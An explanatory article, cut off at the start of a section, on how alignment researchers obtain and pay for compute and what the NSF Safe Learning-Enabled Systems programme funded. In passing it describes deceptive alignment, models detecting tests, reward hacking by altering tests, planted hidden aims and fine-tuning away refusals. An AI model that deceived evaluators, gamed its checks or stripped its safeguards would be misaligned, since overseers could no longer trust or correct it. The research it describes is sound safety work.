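# Funding large compute projects for AI safety: the NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme and the gap in alignment compute funding

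## What is compute, and why does it matter who pays for it?

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models, and by extension the money or access that provides it. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including as the systems become more capable. Much of this research consists of experiments in which researchers train models, alter them, run them many thousands of times and examine the results. Some of these experiments need more compute than a university department, a charity or an independent researcher can ordinarily afford.

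Governments, charities and AI companies have each tried to supply some of the computing that AI safety researchers lack. In 2023 and 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, ran a grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The NSF uses "learning-enabled system" to mean a system with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. Other funders give computer time or computing credits instead of money. People still disagree about how far these efforts meet the need and whether more computing would speed up progress.

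### What alignment researchers study

One problem in AI safety is supervising models whose work is hard to check. A very long computer program or a piece of original research is much harder for a person to check than the answer to a sum, and developers need to tell good work from bad to train a model to produce good work. Researchers call the search for a solution scalable oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes one approach, which is to break a task that is hard to judge into smaller tasks that are easier to judge.

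Another problem is that good behaviour in a test may not predict good behaviour afterwards. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act with some independence, lists "deceptive alignment" among the field's open problems. This is when an agent behaves safely during evaluation but conceals other objectives, which emerge when oversight is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, says it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A model would need this ability to deceive evaluators in this way, but having it does not make the model deceptive.

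The same report describes the inner workings of current models as poorly understood. Researchers studying them try to find which internal calculations produce a given answer, hoping to detect a bad objective directly instead of guessing at it from behaviour. This work depends heavily on the form in which researchers get computing.

### Chips, operations and stages of training

These systems are mostly neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number, or "weight". During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The largest models for which developers publish a figure have about a trillion weights, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI. Adjusting them takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and many processors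 can do most of it at the same time.

The usual chip for the job is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, which requires many small calculations in parallel, as neural networks do. Cloud companies usually rent out computing in GPU-hours, and supercomputer centres usually allocate it in the same unit. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so a job that occupies eight GPUs for a full day takes 192 GPU-hours. The unit doesn't account for differences between chips, though, and a new data-centre GPU gets far more done in an hour than an old gaming card.

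A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, regardless of which chips it used. Engineers also quote FLOP per second, which is easily confused with total FLOP but measures the speed of a chip.

Models require computing at several stages. The first and usually the most expensive is pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. According to Stanford HAI, leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) in runs of more than 100 days. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or tasks. For example, an alignment researcher might deliberately fine-tune a model to hide a flaw, then test whether a detection method finds it. Inference means running a trained model to obtain outputs. A single answer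 costs very little compared with a training run, but an experiment may require many answers, and newer "reasoning" models generate long intermediate steps before each one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much alignment work avoids this cost by starting from an existing model. But the researcher then needs a suitable model as well as processors, and funding for the processors doesn't guarantee that the model's owner will provide it.

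### Four ways to get computing

Researchers get their computing mainly from hardware they own, machines they rent, time on a shared supercomputer, and credits for a company's model. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, describe how American academics combine these, often prototyping a method on a laboratory's own machines before moving to larger ones.

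Owned hardware ranges from a single workstation with a gaming card to a small cluster of data-centre GPUs shared by a laboratory's members. The owner decides what runs and when. Researchers can use this hardware to load an open-weight model (one whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and inspect), record its internal states while it runs, and retrain it. Ready access matters a good deal to academics because AI conferences have frequent submission deadlines, and queues for machines elsewhere may be longest just when a student needs results. But Gil and Jha found that graduate students often maintain these clusters, dealing with failed machines and software upgrades when they could be doing research. They also found that researchers steer their agendas towards what the available machines can handle, so a small cluster limits which questions a group asks.

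Rented cloud machines give much the same freedom for as long as the researcher pays. The provider maintains the hardware, and a group can rent many GPUs for a week and then return them, which suits an occasional large experiment better than buying does. But every failed run costs money, and exploratory research produces many of them. The group also loses access when its grant ends.

An in-kind allocation is a grant of machine time or credits instead of money. Here it means hours on a shared supercomputer, which may belong to the researcher's own university or to a national network. University clusters typically have a few hundred data-centre GPUs, so an allocation can allow experiments far too large for a laboratory's own equipment. Researchers can usually inspect and retrain any open-weight model that fits on the machine, as they could on their own hardware. However, they have to wait in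 a queue and work with software that somebody else has set up, and they cannot use the hours to pay salaries. Large allocations also require a competitive proposal that describes the work and its expected results in advance. Gil and Jha note that this puts AI researchers at a disadvantage, since the experiments that need the most computing tend to be the least predictable.

API credits, by contrast, are prepaid use of a model that runs on the company's own machines. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, so a researcher's program can send questions to the model over the internet. Credits give a person with a laptop access to some of the most capable models, with no hardware to buy or maintain, but they do not normally let that person inspect the model's internals or retrain it freely.

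*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three increasing levels of access to a model. With "black-box" access, a researcher can query the model and read its outputs. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. "White-box" access is full access, including activations (the values inside the network as it processes an input), gradients (which show how a change in each weight would change the result) and the ability to fine-tune.

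Ordinary API credits buy black-box access or something close to it. Researchers can use them to test, for instance, whether a model answers differently when the question hints that it is part of an evaluation. The credits are of little use for finding the internal calculation responsible, or for checking whether removing it changes the behaviour. Experiments run through an API can also be hard to replicate, because the company can replace the model behind it and a second team may then find that the original is gone. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open-weight model on their own disk.

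A researcher with a million GPU-hours on a supercomputer can do white-box work on an open-weight model but not on one whose weights never leave the company. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, the most common form of release. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common.

### The scale of company computing

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and academia produced none. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 87 notable models from industry, or 91.6% of the total, and one from academia. Both sets of figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects models by hand for qualities such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations. This selection probably favours organisations with the most compute, so the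 percentages describe the leading edge of the field much better than they describe AI research as a whole.

At the end of October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to make $720 billion to $740 billion of capital investments that year, according to the tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion by taking the top of each range and adding SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Most of the four companies' money is going to AI, according to New York Times reporting cited in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. These sums cover buildings and networks as well as chips, and the machines serve paying customers as well as researchers, so it would be a mistake to compare the totals with an alignment grant as if they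 were research budgets.

The largest operating AI data centre is the New Carlisle site of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, with capacity for about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The New Carlisle figure is a capacity estimate based partly on satellite images and permits, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

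The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and it passed the equivalent of 300,000 H100s (a data-centre GPU from the chip maker Nvidia) in June 2025. The typical academic AI researcher in a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite could use about four GPUs at a time.

### Why some of the work should happen outside the companies

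The companies that have the machines already do a great deal of alignment research. The main argument for also paying people elsewhere is that they can check the companies' work. A company that tests its own model usually has a release date in view, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary and that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Even when a company acts in good faith, readers of its safety claims have reason to want a second opinion from somebody with less at stake.

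Outside researchers currently have difficulty checking developers' safety claims. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which Stanford HAI says limits outsiders' ability to reproduce results and validate those claims. Companies do test for alignment, but according to the same survey, quoted in AI News, they rarely report the results on a common set of benchmarks, so readers can seldom compare models from different companies. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators bring different methods and can expose a developer's blind spots, and that a developer cannot select only its best runs when someone else conducts the tests. Their paper concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, which are only a part of alignment research, but the reasoning applies fairly easily to the rest. One weakness in the argument is that an evaluator who depends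 on a company's goodwill for future access is not fully independent of it.

Outsiders also choose different questions. A university group can spend years on a problem with no bearing on any product. Conference deadlines closely govern academic work, so this freedom has limits, but the pressures are at least different from those in a company. Academics also normally publish their work. Some already use large company clusters through internships and joint projects, but Gil and Jha report that the resulting research can't always be published or shared. Many AI faculty hold a second post in industry to get the same access. These researchers learn what large-scale experiments can show, but often aren't allowed to tell their colleagues.

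The counterargument is serious because the companies hold the most capable models and employ many of the researchers who know them best. Company researchers can examine a model months before release, with full access to its weights and training history, while outside researchers often work on smaller open-weight models and can't be sure that their findings carry over. The difference in capability is sometimes smaller than the difference in size suggests. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But similar test scores do not establish that two models would deceive an overseer in similar ways, or at all.

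The companies could narrow the gap by giving outside researchers deeper access, but they have reasons for caution. Someone with permission to fine-tune a model and study its safety filters would learn things useful to an attacker, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with safeguards that other industries already use, but concede that some of the technical tools for granting deep access without exposing the weights are still too inefficient and burdensome for reliable use at scale. So for now, money for computing helps outside researchers most where the weights are already public, because work on a closed model first requires the company's permission, which a grant cannot buy.

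## Why do some alignment experiments cost so much?

Researchers can estimate the cost of training a model from its size and the amount of text it will learn from. They estimate the number of arithmetic operations, divide by the speed of each chip to get GPU-hours, and multiply by the hourly rental price. The result is rough, but accurate enough to distinguish a $50,000 experiment from a $10 million one.

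### From model size to GPU-hours

For every token a model reads in training, each of its parameters (another word for weights) takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, as the model works out its prediction. The training algorithm then goes backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. The total is six:

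FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens therefore needs about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those parameters.

Nvidia lists the peak speed of its H100 chip as 989 trillion FLOP per second on the 16-bit numbers usually used in training. Real training runs fall well short of this because GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other GPUs. Engineers call the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job.

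GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds)

Training the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 29,500 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. One H100 would take more than three years, while 128 would finish in just under ten days. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has ten times the parameters and fifteen times the data, so training it takes 150 times as many GPU-hours, or about 4.4 million. The same 128 GPUs would take almost four years.

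A published project allows a check on the 40% utilisation figure. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens by a team from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The formula predicts about 16,000 H100-hours per model, and the team reported 15,632. The team also reported 56% utilisation, but that probably includes arithmetic that the factor of six leaves out. Its settings appear to include a memory-saving method in which GPUs discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which adds roughly a third to the work.

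Less experienced teams may do much worse. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed the training of well-known models on the kinds of GPU that universities own. With default settings, training took about six times as long as the GPUs' peak speed implied. With the best settings they found, training was on average 4.3 times faster than with the defaults. Two groups with identical grants could therefore do very different amounts of research, depending on who does the engineering.

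### What a GPU-hour costs in late 2026

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price across 34 providers that week was $3.53. The index gives more weight to large deals, so it probably reflects discounts that a small research group would not get.

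The chip research firm SemiAnalysis combines prices from large clouds, specialist clouds and marketplaces into a composite measure. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.82 per H100-hour, close to the lower figure. Amazon charges $5.97 per H100-hour for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). A university whose purchasing rules favour the largest cloud companies may pay closer to Amazon's price. The estimates below use $2.75, about what a buyer with some volume pays.

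| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.70 | Cost at $2.75 | Cost at $3.53 | Cost at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One *Deep Ignorance* model | 15,632 | $27,000 | $43,000 | $55,000 | $93,000 |
| 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 29,500 | $50,000 | $81,000 | $104,000 | $176,000 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | $7.5 million | $12.2 million | $15.6 million | $26.4 million |

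The $1.70 column shows the price available on a one-year contract in October 2025, when the market bottomed out. Prices had been falling for two years. SemiAnalysis records that the composite index dropped from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, so a researcher could reasonably expect a fixed grant to buy more computing each year.

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 per GPU-hour by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. GPUs available without a long commitment sold out. A group that had budgeted $50,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model in October would have needed $69,000 in March.

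Estimates of how H100 rental prices have changed since January differ. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that they had risen 35%, and that prices for the newer H200 had risen 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, whereas the SemiAnalysis composite for the H100 was at about its January level. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in making demand look strong, and "up to" describes the most extreme contracts, but most of the other evidence also suggests that prices rose.

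Rental prices began to fall in late November, at least for newer chips. New US rules threatened to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Asian data centres, so the data centres' owners began offering the capacity to American buyers. The price of Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden excess of supply. If the excess lasts, H100s should become cheaper too, but a researcher writing a two-year budget now would be unwise to count on that.

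### Why one run is rarely enough

The prices above are for one successful training run. An experiment needs at least two, because researchers can only measure the effect of a change to the training by comparing the altered model with an otherwise identical one. Researchers call each version an arm and the unaltered version the control.

Training also involves chance, because a model's weights start as random numbers and the order of the data is usually random too. A number called a seed determines these random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce somewhat different models. If an altered model deceives its users slightly less often than the control, the team has to train several of each to tell whether the alteration or the seed caused the difference.

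Suppose a team wants to compare two ways of altering the training data with a control, and to train each version from three seeds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these nine runs would cost $730,000, compared with $81,000 for a single run. Some runs will also fail because of a bug, a broken machine or a badly chosen setting, and the team will need trial runs to find settings that work. If the failed and trial runs add a third to the cost, the project comes to about $970,000. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the nine successful runs alone would cost about $110 million, which almost nobody outside the largest companies could afford.

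Teams save money by repeating small runs and doing the large one only once. This is sensible, but it means that the most expensive results in the field often have the weakest statistics. Grant applications also tend to understate the total cost, because it's easy to calculate the cost of the planned runs but hard to predict how many will go wrong. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, report negative results from their attempts to train models on documents written by another AI system, and the computing for those attempts added to the project's cost.

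### Experiments on finished models

Working on a model that somebody else has already trained avoids most of this expense. The cheapest kind of experiment is an evaluation through an API. Producing a token takes only about two operations per parameter, because it doesn't require working backwards through the network. Generating 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each from a 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training, because they must repeatedly fetch the weights from memory to produce a little text each time. Even at 5% utilisation, the job takes only about 16 GPU-hours, or $43. This is a rough estimate of the computing cost, and the API price depends on the company's own costs and margins.

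Much useful work can be done at this level of computing. One project built a lie detector that works by putting a fixed set of unrelated follow-up questions to a model after a suspected lie and using the answers to predict whether the model lied. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that gives researchers access to computing, lists the project among the work its machines supported.

Evaluations cost more when the model has to carry out a long task instead of answering a question. An attempt at a programming project might use a million tokens, 500 times as many as each answer above, and 10,000 such attempts would cost about $22,000 in computing. Kress said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer, while many GPU rentals became more expensive. The lower token prices have helped researchers who only need to query a model, but not those who need to study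 its internals.

Evaluating a small model would be cheaper still, but the results might be of little use. A model that cannot recognise a test cannot change its behaviour for one, so its good behaviour is not evidence of how models that can recognise tests will behave. The same problem arises with any risk that depends on a model's ability to plan or to understand its overseer.

Fine-tuning comes next in price. Researchers use it to deliberately plant a fault in a model, such as a habit of flattering the user or a hidden aim. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for research. This usually takes little data. A project on the CAIS list spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions.

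The largest fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, that takes about nine GPU-hours, or $24 by the formula. Training the original model took more than 1,800 times as many tokens. This difference helps explain why fine-tuning is so popular among researchers with small budgets, and why it worries people who release open-weight models with safeguards that anyone can try to train away.

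The weakness of a model organism is that its fault is artificial. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A detection method might find a planted fault because it lies in this wrapper, but miss one that developed over trillions of tokens of training. Small models make this problem worse. They may learn to repeat the words of a hidden aim without being able to pursue it through a long task, so a detector that works on them may be responding only to the words.

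### Tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal calculations, can cost anything from almost nothing to more than a pre-training run. A researcher with one GPU can load a small open-weight model and study a single answer. The large expenses come from building tools that cover a whole model.

The best-known tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder. When a model processes a token, each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, which are very hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite these activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Ideally, each item corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a programming language or a tone of flattery. Researchers can then look for items that become active when a model deceives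 someone, and suppress those items to see what changes.

Researchers need activations from a great deal of text to train the autoencoder. The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations from a billion tokens take up about 260 terabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers that are twice as wide, and the same text would then produce about 1,300 terabytes. Researchers can avoid storing the activations by rerunning the model whenever they need them, but then they pay for the computing each time.

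By the formula, training a single autoencoder with a dictionary of about 130,000 items on a billion tokens of activations from one of those 4,096-number layers takes less than five GPU-hours. But researchers don't know beforehand which layer matters, how large the dictionary should be or how few items each description should use. If they cover all 32 layers, three places within each layer and five settings, they must train 480 autoencoders, which takes about 2,200 GPU-hours or $6,000. Larger models, larger dictionaries and more training text all multiply that figure.

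Google DeepMind has covered the cost of training sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models and released them publicly as Gemma Scope, with a successor for Gemma 3. Anyone can download these tools and use them on modest hardware, but they only fit the models they were made for, so a group studying a different model needs new ones. Researchers can't always switch to a smaller model either, because it may not do what they want to study. For example, if a small model never plans a deception, they can't use it to find the internal calculations behind such planning.

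### Experiments that train at scale

Fine-tuning a finished model can't settle some questions about what a model learns during pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* examined whether an open-weight model would be safer if it had never been trained on text about certain dangerous subjects. After pre-training, companies usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users of an open-weight model can undo this by fine-tuning it. O'Brien and colleagues thought it would be harder to add knowledge that the model had never acquired.

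The team tested the idea on biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A filter searched roughly 410 million documents for 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strict version of the experiment removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training data. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage of training and put harmless ones back. The team trained models from scratch on each version of the data and on the unfiltered original, using the same architecture and number of tokens for every model.

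The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons, where guessing would score 25%. Three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the wording of the choices alone, so the team removed those. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones about 34%. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general abilities. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject, more than ten times what O'Brien and colleagues found for the existing safeguards they tested. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for instance from a search engine, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined this with fine-tuning.

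A much smaller model would have been unsuitable because the unfiltered control has to score well above chance on the benchmark before anyone can measure the effect of filtering out the dangerous material. If the control had scored 28%, filtering could have lowered the score by only three points before it reached the 25% expected from guessing. The team trained only until the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full set of questions, then used the rest of its computing for more filtering experiments.

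A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pre-training, enough for about eleven such runs at $2.75 per GPU-hour. FLOP is an imperfect guide to cost, as the filter shows. Its language model used less than 1% as much arithmetic as training did, yet the complete filtering job occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU-hours, which is 18% of a training run. Part of the job was searching for words, which involves little arithmetic.

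The same design can be used to study alignment. Researchers could remove stories in which an AI system betrays its makers, or add stories in which one behaves well, and see whether the trained model acts differently. But a model of 7 billion parameters may not be capable of the behaviour that worries them, and it is unclear whether filtering would work as well on larger models, which might infer the missing facts. Three arms of the 70-billion-parameter example would cost about $37 million. No public result settles the matter at that scale, largely because of the price.

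Reinforcement learning has a different pattern of costs. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Alignment researchers care about this stage because a model may learn to earn a high score without doing what the designers wanted, for example by altering the tests that check the code it writes.

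A 70-billion-parameter model trained for 2,000 rounds, each with 2,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens, produces 40 billion tokens. Training on those tokens takes about 12,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. Generating them requires only a third as much arithmetic but takes more than 31,000 GPU-hours, because utilisation is only 5%. The total is about 43,000 GPU-hours, or $119,000, for one experimental arm and one random seed, not counting the cost of the computers on which the model practises. This is more than it costs to pre-train the 7-billion-parameter model.

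A smaller model would cost less, roughly in proportion to its size, but it might never discover the loophole that the researchers want to study. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and finding a flaw in a test takes some skill. A researcher could put an obvious loophole in the task so that the small model finds it, but this wouldn't show whether the model would look for a subtle one.

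The newest expense is research done by AI agents, which can propose an experiment, write the code, run it and decide what to try next. The researcher pays for the agent's tokens and for every experiment it launches, and a team of agents can launch far more experiments than a team of students. A hundred agents that each run one $24 fine-tuning job a day spend $2,400 a day on those jobs, or $72,000 over a 30-day month. If each agent pre-trained a model instead, the cost would exhaust any academic budget within a day.

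The time human researchers need to think of experiments and write the code has always limited demand for computing. Agents loosen that limit, but they may also waste a lot of computing on poor ideas, so the amount they use doesn't measure progress. Small models can't replace large ones in experiments that test how well agents can do alignment research or whether their results can be trusted, because the answer depends on how capable the agent is.

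### Why a thousand separate GPUs are not a cluster

The formula treats GPU-hours as interchangeable. For many experiments they aren't, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model occupy 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so running it in that form takes at least two H100s. Training takes more memory because the GPUs must also hold each weight's gradient and several other numbers used to choose the next adjustment. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,120 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model would fill 14 H100s, with no room left for activations. Methods that freeze the original weights and train a small number of extra ones need much less memory, so they can fine-tune large models on a few GPUs, but they don't replace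 pre-training.

Khandelwal and colleagues could not train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a single GPU of any of the four types they tried, even with every memory-saving method they had. Training would have taken 220 days on two H100s and 32 days on eight. It would have been almost seven times as fast with four times as many chips, probably because two H100s had so little memory that they had to keep moving data in and out.

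When engineers split a model among several GPUs, the chips must regularly exchange data. Even when every GPU can hold a full copy, the copies must combine what they have learned after each step to stay identical. The *Deep Ignorance* runs went through about 131,000 steps in five days on 128 H100s, or one step every 3.4 seconds. At each step, the GPUs had to combine gradients for 6.9 billion parameters, about 14 gigabytes of data at two bytes each. Sending that much data once over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office network would take nearly two minutes. The five-day run would then take more than five months, with expensive chips idle for most of it.

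A cluster solves this with high-speed connections between the GPUs in each machine and between machines. These connections are a large part of what a customer pays for, and universities often lack them. In the same 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues that found a typical academic could use about four GPUs, 41% of respondents said their institution's system did not support jobs that span several machines. Some training methods exchange data less often, but a researcher who used one would have to show that the change in method had not affected the behaviour under study.

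Separate GPUs work well for evaluations, small fine-tuning jobs and repeated runs of small models, because these jobs don't depend on each other. A thousand scattered gaming cards could do much of that work, but they could not pre-train the 70-billion-parameter model in any reasonable time.

Linked machines are also harder to rent for a short period. Contracts of three months or more typically require a quarter of the price in advance, according to SemiAnalysis. A 90-day contract for 128 H100s at $2.75 per GPU-hour costs $760,000, with $190,000 due at the start, even though the 7-billion-parameter model needs the machines for only ten days. Amazon rents reserved capacity for shorter periods, but at the $5.97 per GPU-hour that IntuitionLabs lists, ten days on 128 GPUs cost about $183,000, more than twice the formula's $81,000.

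## What did the NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme fund?

The largest award available under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was $1.5 million, for up to four years of work, according to NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), also known as NSF 23-562. The planned budget was $20 million, split equally between two rounds of about nine awards each, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a US charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

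### Who could apply and who chose the projects

NSF offered two sizes of award. A Foundation project could cost up to $800,000 and last up to three years. A Synergy project could cost from $800,001 to $1.5 million and last up to four years, but the team had to run experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF expected to make at most five Foundation and four Synergy awards per round, for a total of $10 million if every team got the maximum.

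Only accredited US universities and colleges and US non-profits directly associated with research or education could apply. Companies and independent researchers could not, but outsiders could join an eligible team as consultants or unpaid collaborators. Nobody could be a senior member of more than two funded projects.

NSF decided which proposals to fund, even though some of the money was private. Its programme officers chose outside experts, usually three to ten, to review each proposal, and NSF staff then made the awards. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read the proposals, the unsigned reviews and the panels' summaries. NSF also agreed to share the projects' progress reports with them. Employees of the two organisations could not take part in any proposal, even without pay.

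Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. If the partners gave nothing more, the rest was federal money. NSF could also reach academics who might never have applied to a private funder interested in AI risk, but Open Philanthropy gave up control over which projects got the money. It is hard to know how much NSF would have spent on similar research anyway.

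### What counted as a safety guarantee

The programme aimed to apply safety principles that engineers learned from building bridges and aeroplanes to software, according to Federal News Network. Michael Littman, an NSF division director, told the outlet that software should remain safe even as it adapts to new data.

NSF wanted "end-to-end" guarantees, which cover the behaviour of a whole system and not just the part that learns. For a self-driving car, such a guarantee would be about collisions. Even if the car's neural network recognised 99.9% of the pedestrians in a set of photographs, that wouldn't establish how often the car would hit somebody, because collisions also depend on the planning software, the brakes, the weather and which pedestrians the network misses.

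Each team had to state precisely what its system would or would not do, and under what assumptions about its environment. It had to support the claim with analysis, backed by experiments, a mathematical proof or both. NSF accepted that checking every possible input might be impossible, and expected many teams to test their systems on data generated systematically from realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions.

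A simple statistical guarantee shows how this can work. Suppose a team wants to claim that its car has a collision on fewer than one trip in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of completing *n* trips without a collision would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 trips. So if the team simulates 30,000 trips without a collision, it can make that claim with 95% confidence. But the claim only applies to real roads if the simulated trips resemble real ones.

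*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) covers a meeting of the programme's grant holders and other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. The participants recognised that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and rely on assumptions about inputs that may not hold in practice. Worst-case guarantees cover every input within stated limits, but the tools for proving them work poorly on large systems.

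The problem is worse for alignment, because nothing in the calculation would reveal that a model had recognised the 30,000 trials as tests.

### The four required sections and the exclusions

NSF required four labelled sections in every proposal and returned without review any that lacked one:

- "Components" described the parts of the system and explained why they suited it.
- "Rationale" set out in plain language what safety meant for the system and why it mattered.
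- "Safety Plan" listed the assumptions about the environment and gave a method for establishing how far the system had the promised safety properties.
- "Validation" explained how the team would test that method through simulation, prototypes and work with real systems, which could be small-scale versions.

The programme excluded proposals that applied existing machine learning methods without considering matters such as uncertainty and rare events, that studied a learning-enabled system without studying its safety, or that expected safety to follow from better accuracy on standard tasks. The rule on accuracy was a sensible precaution, since almost any improvement to an AI system can be presented as making it safer.

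NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. This ruled out much work on language models, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards with prompts or attackers from corrupting its training data. *Deep Ignorance* would probably have been ineligible too, because it tested whether models trained on filtered data could withstand attempts to restore dangerous knowledge. NSF funds computer security through other programmes, so the exclusion made administrative sense. But safety and security are hard to separate in a chatbot, since any user may be trying to get around its safeguards.

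Much alignment research was still eligible. NSF's examples of unsafe behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment. NSF also invited methods for reverse-engineering models and interpreting their internal logic.

The harder requirement for alignment researchers was to define safety precisely. Engineers can define what it means for a drone not to hit the ceiling because they can measure its position, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a chatbot is honest. NSF allowed safety plans based on experiments instead of mathematics, but even an experiment needs an agreed measure of success. According to the workshop report, formal verification often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning, and strong bounds on the behaviour of large language models are difficult to achieve in practice. The rules therefore suited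 researchers working on physical machines better than those working on language models.

### The first round

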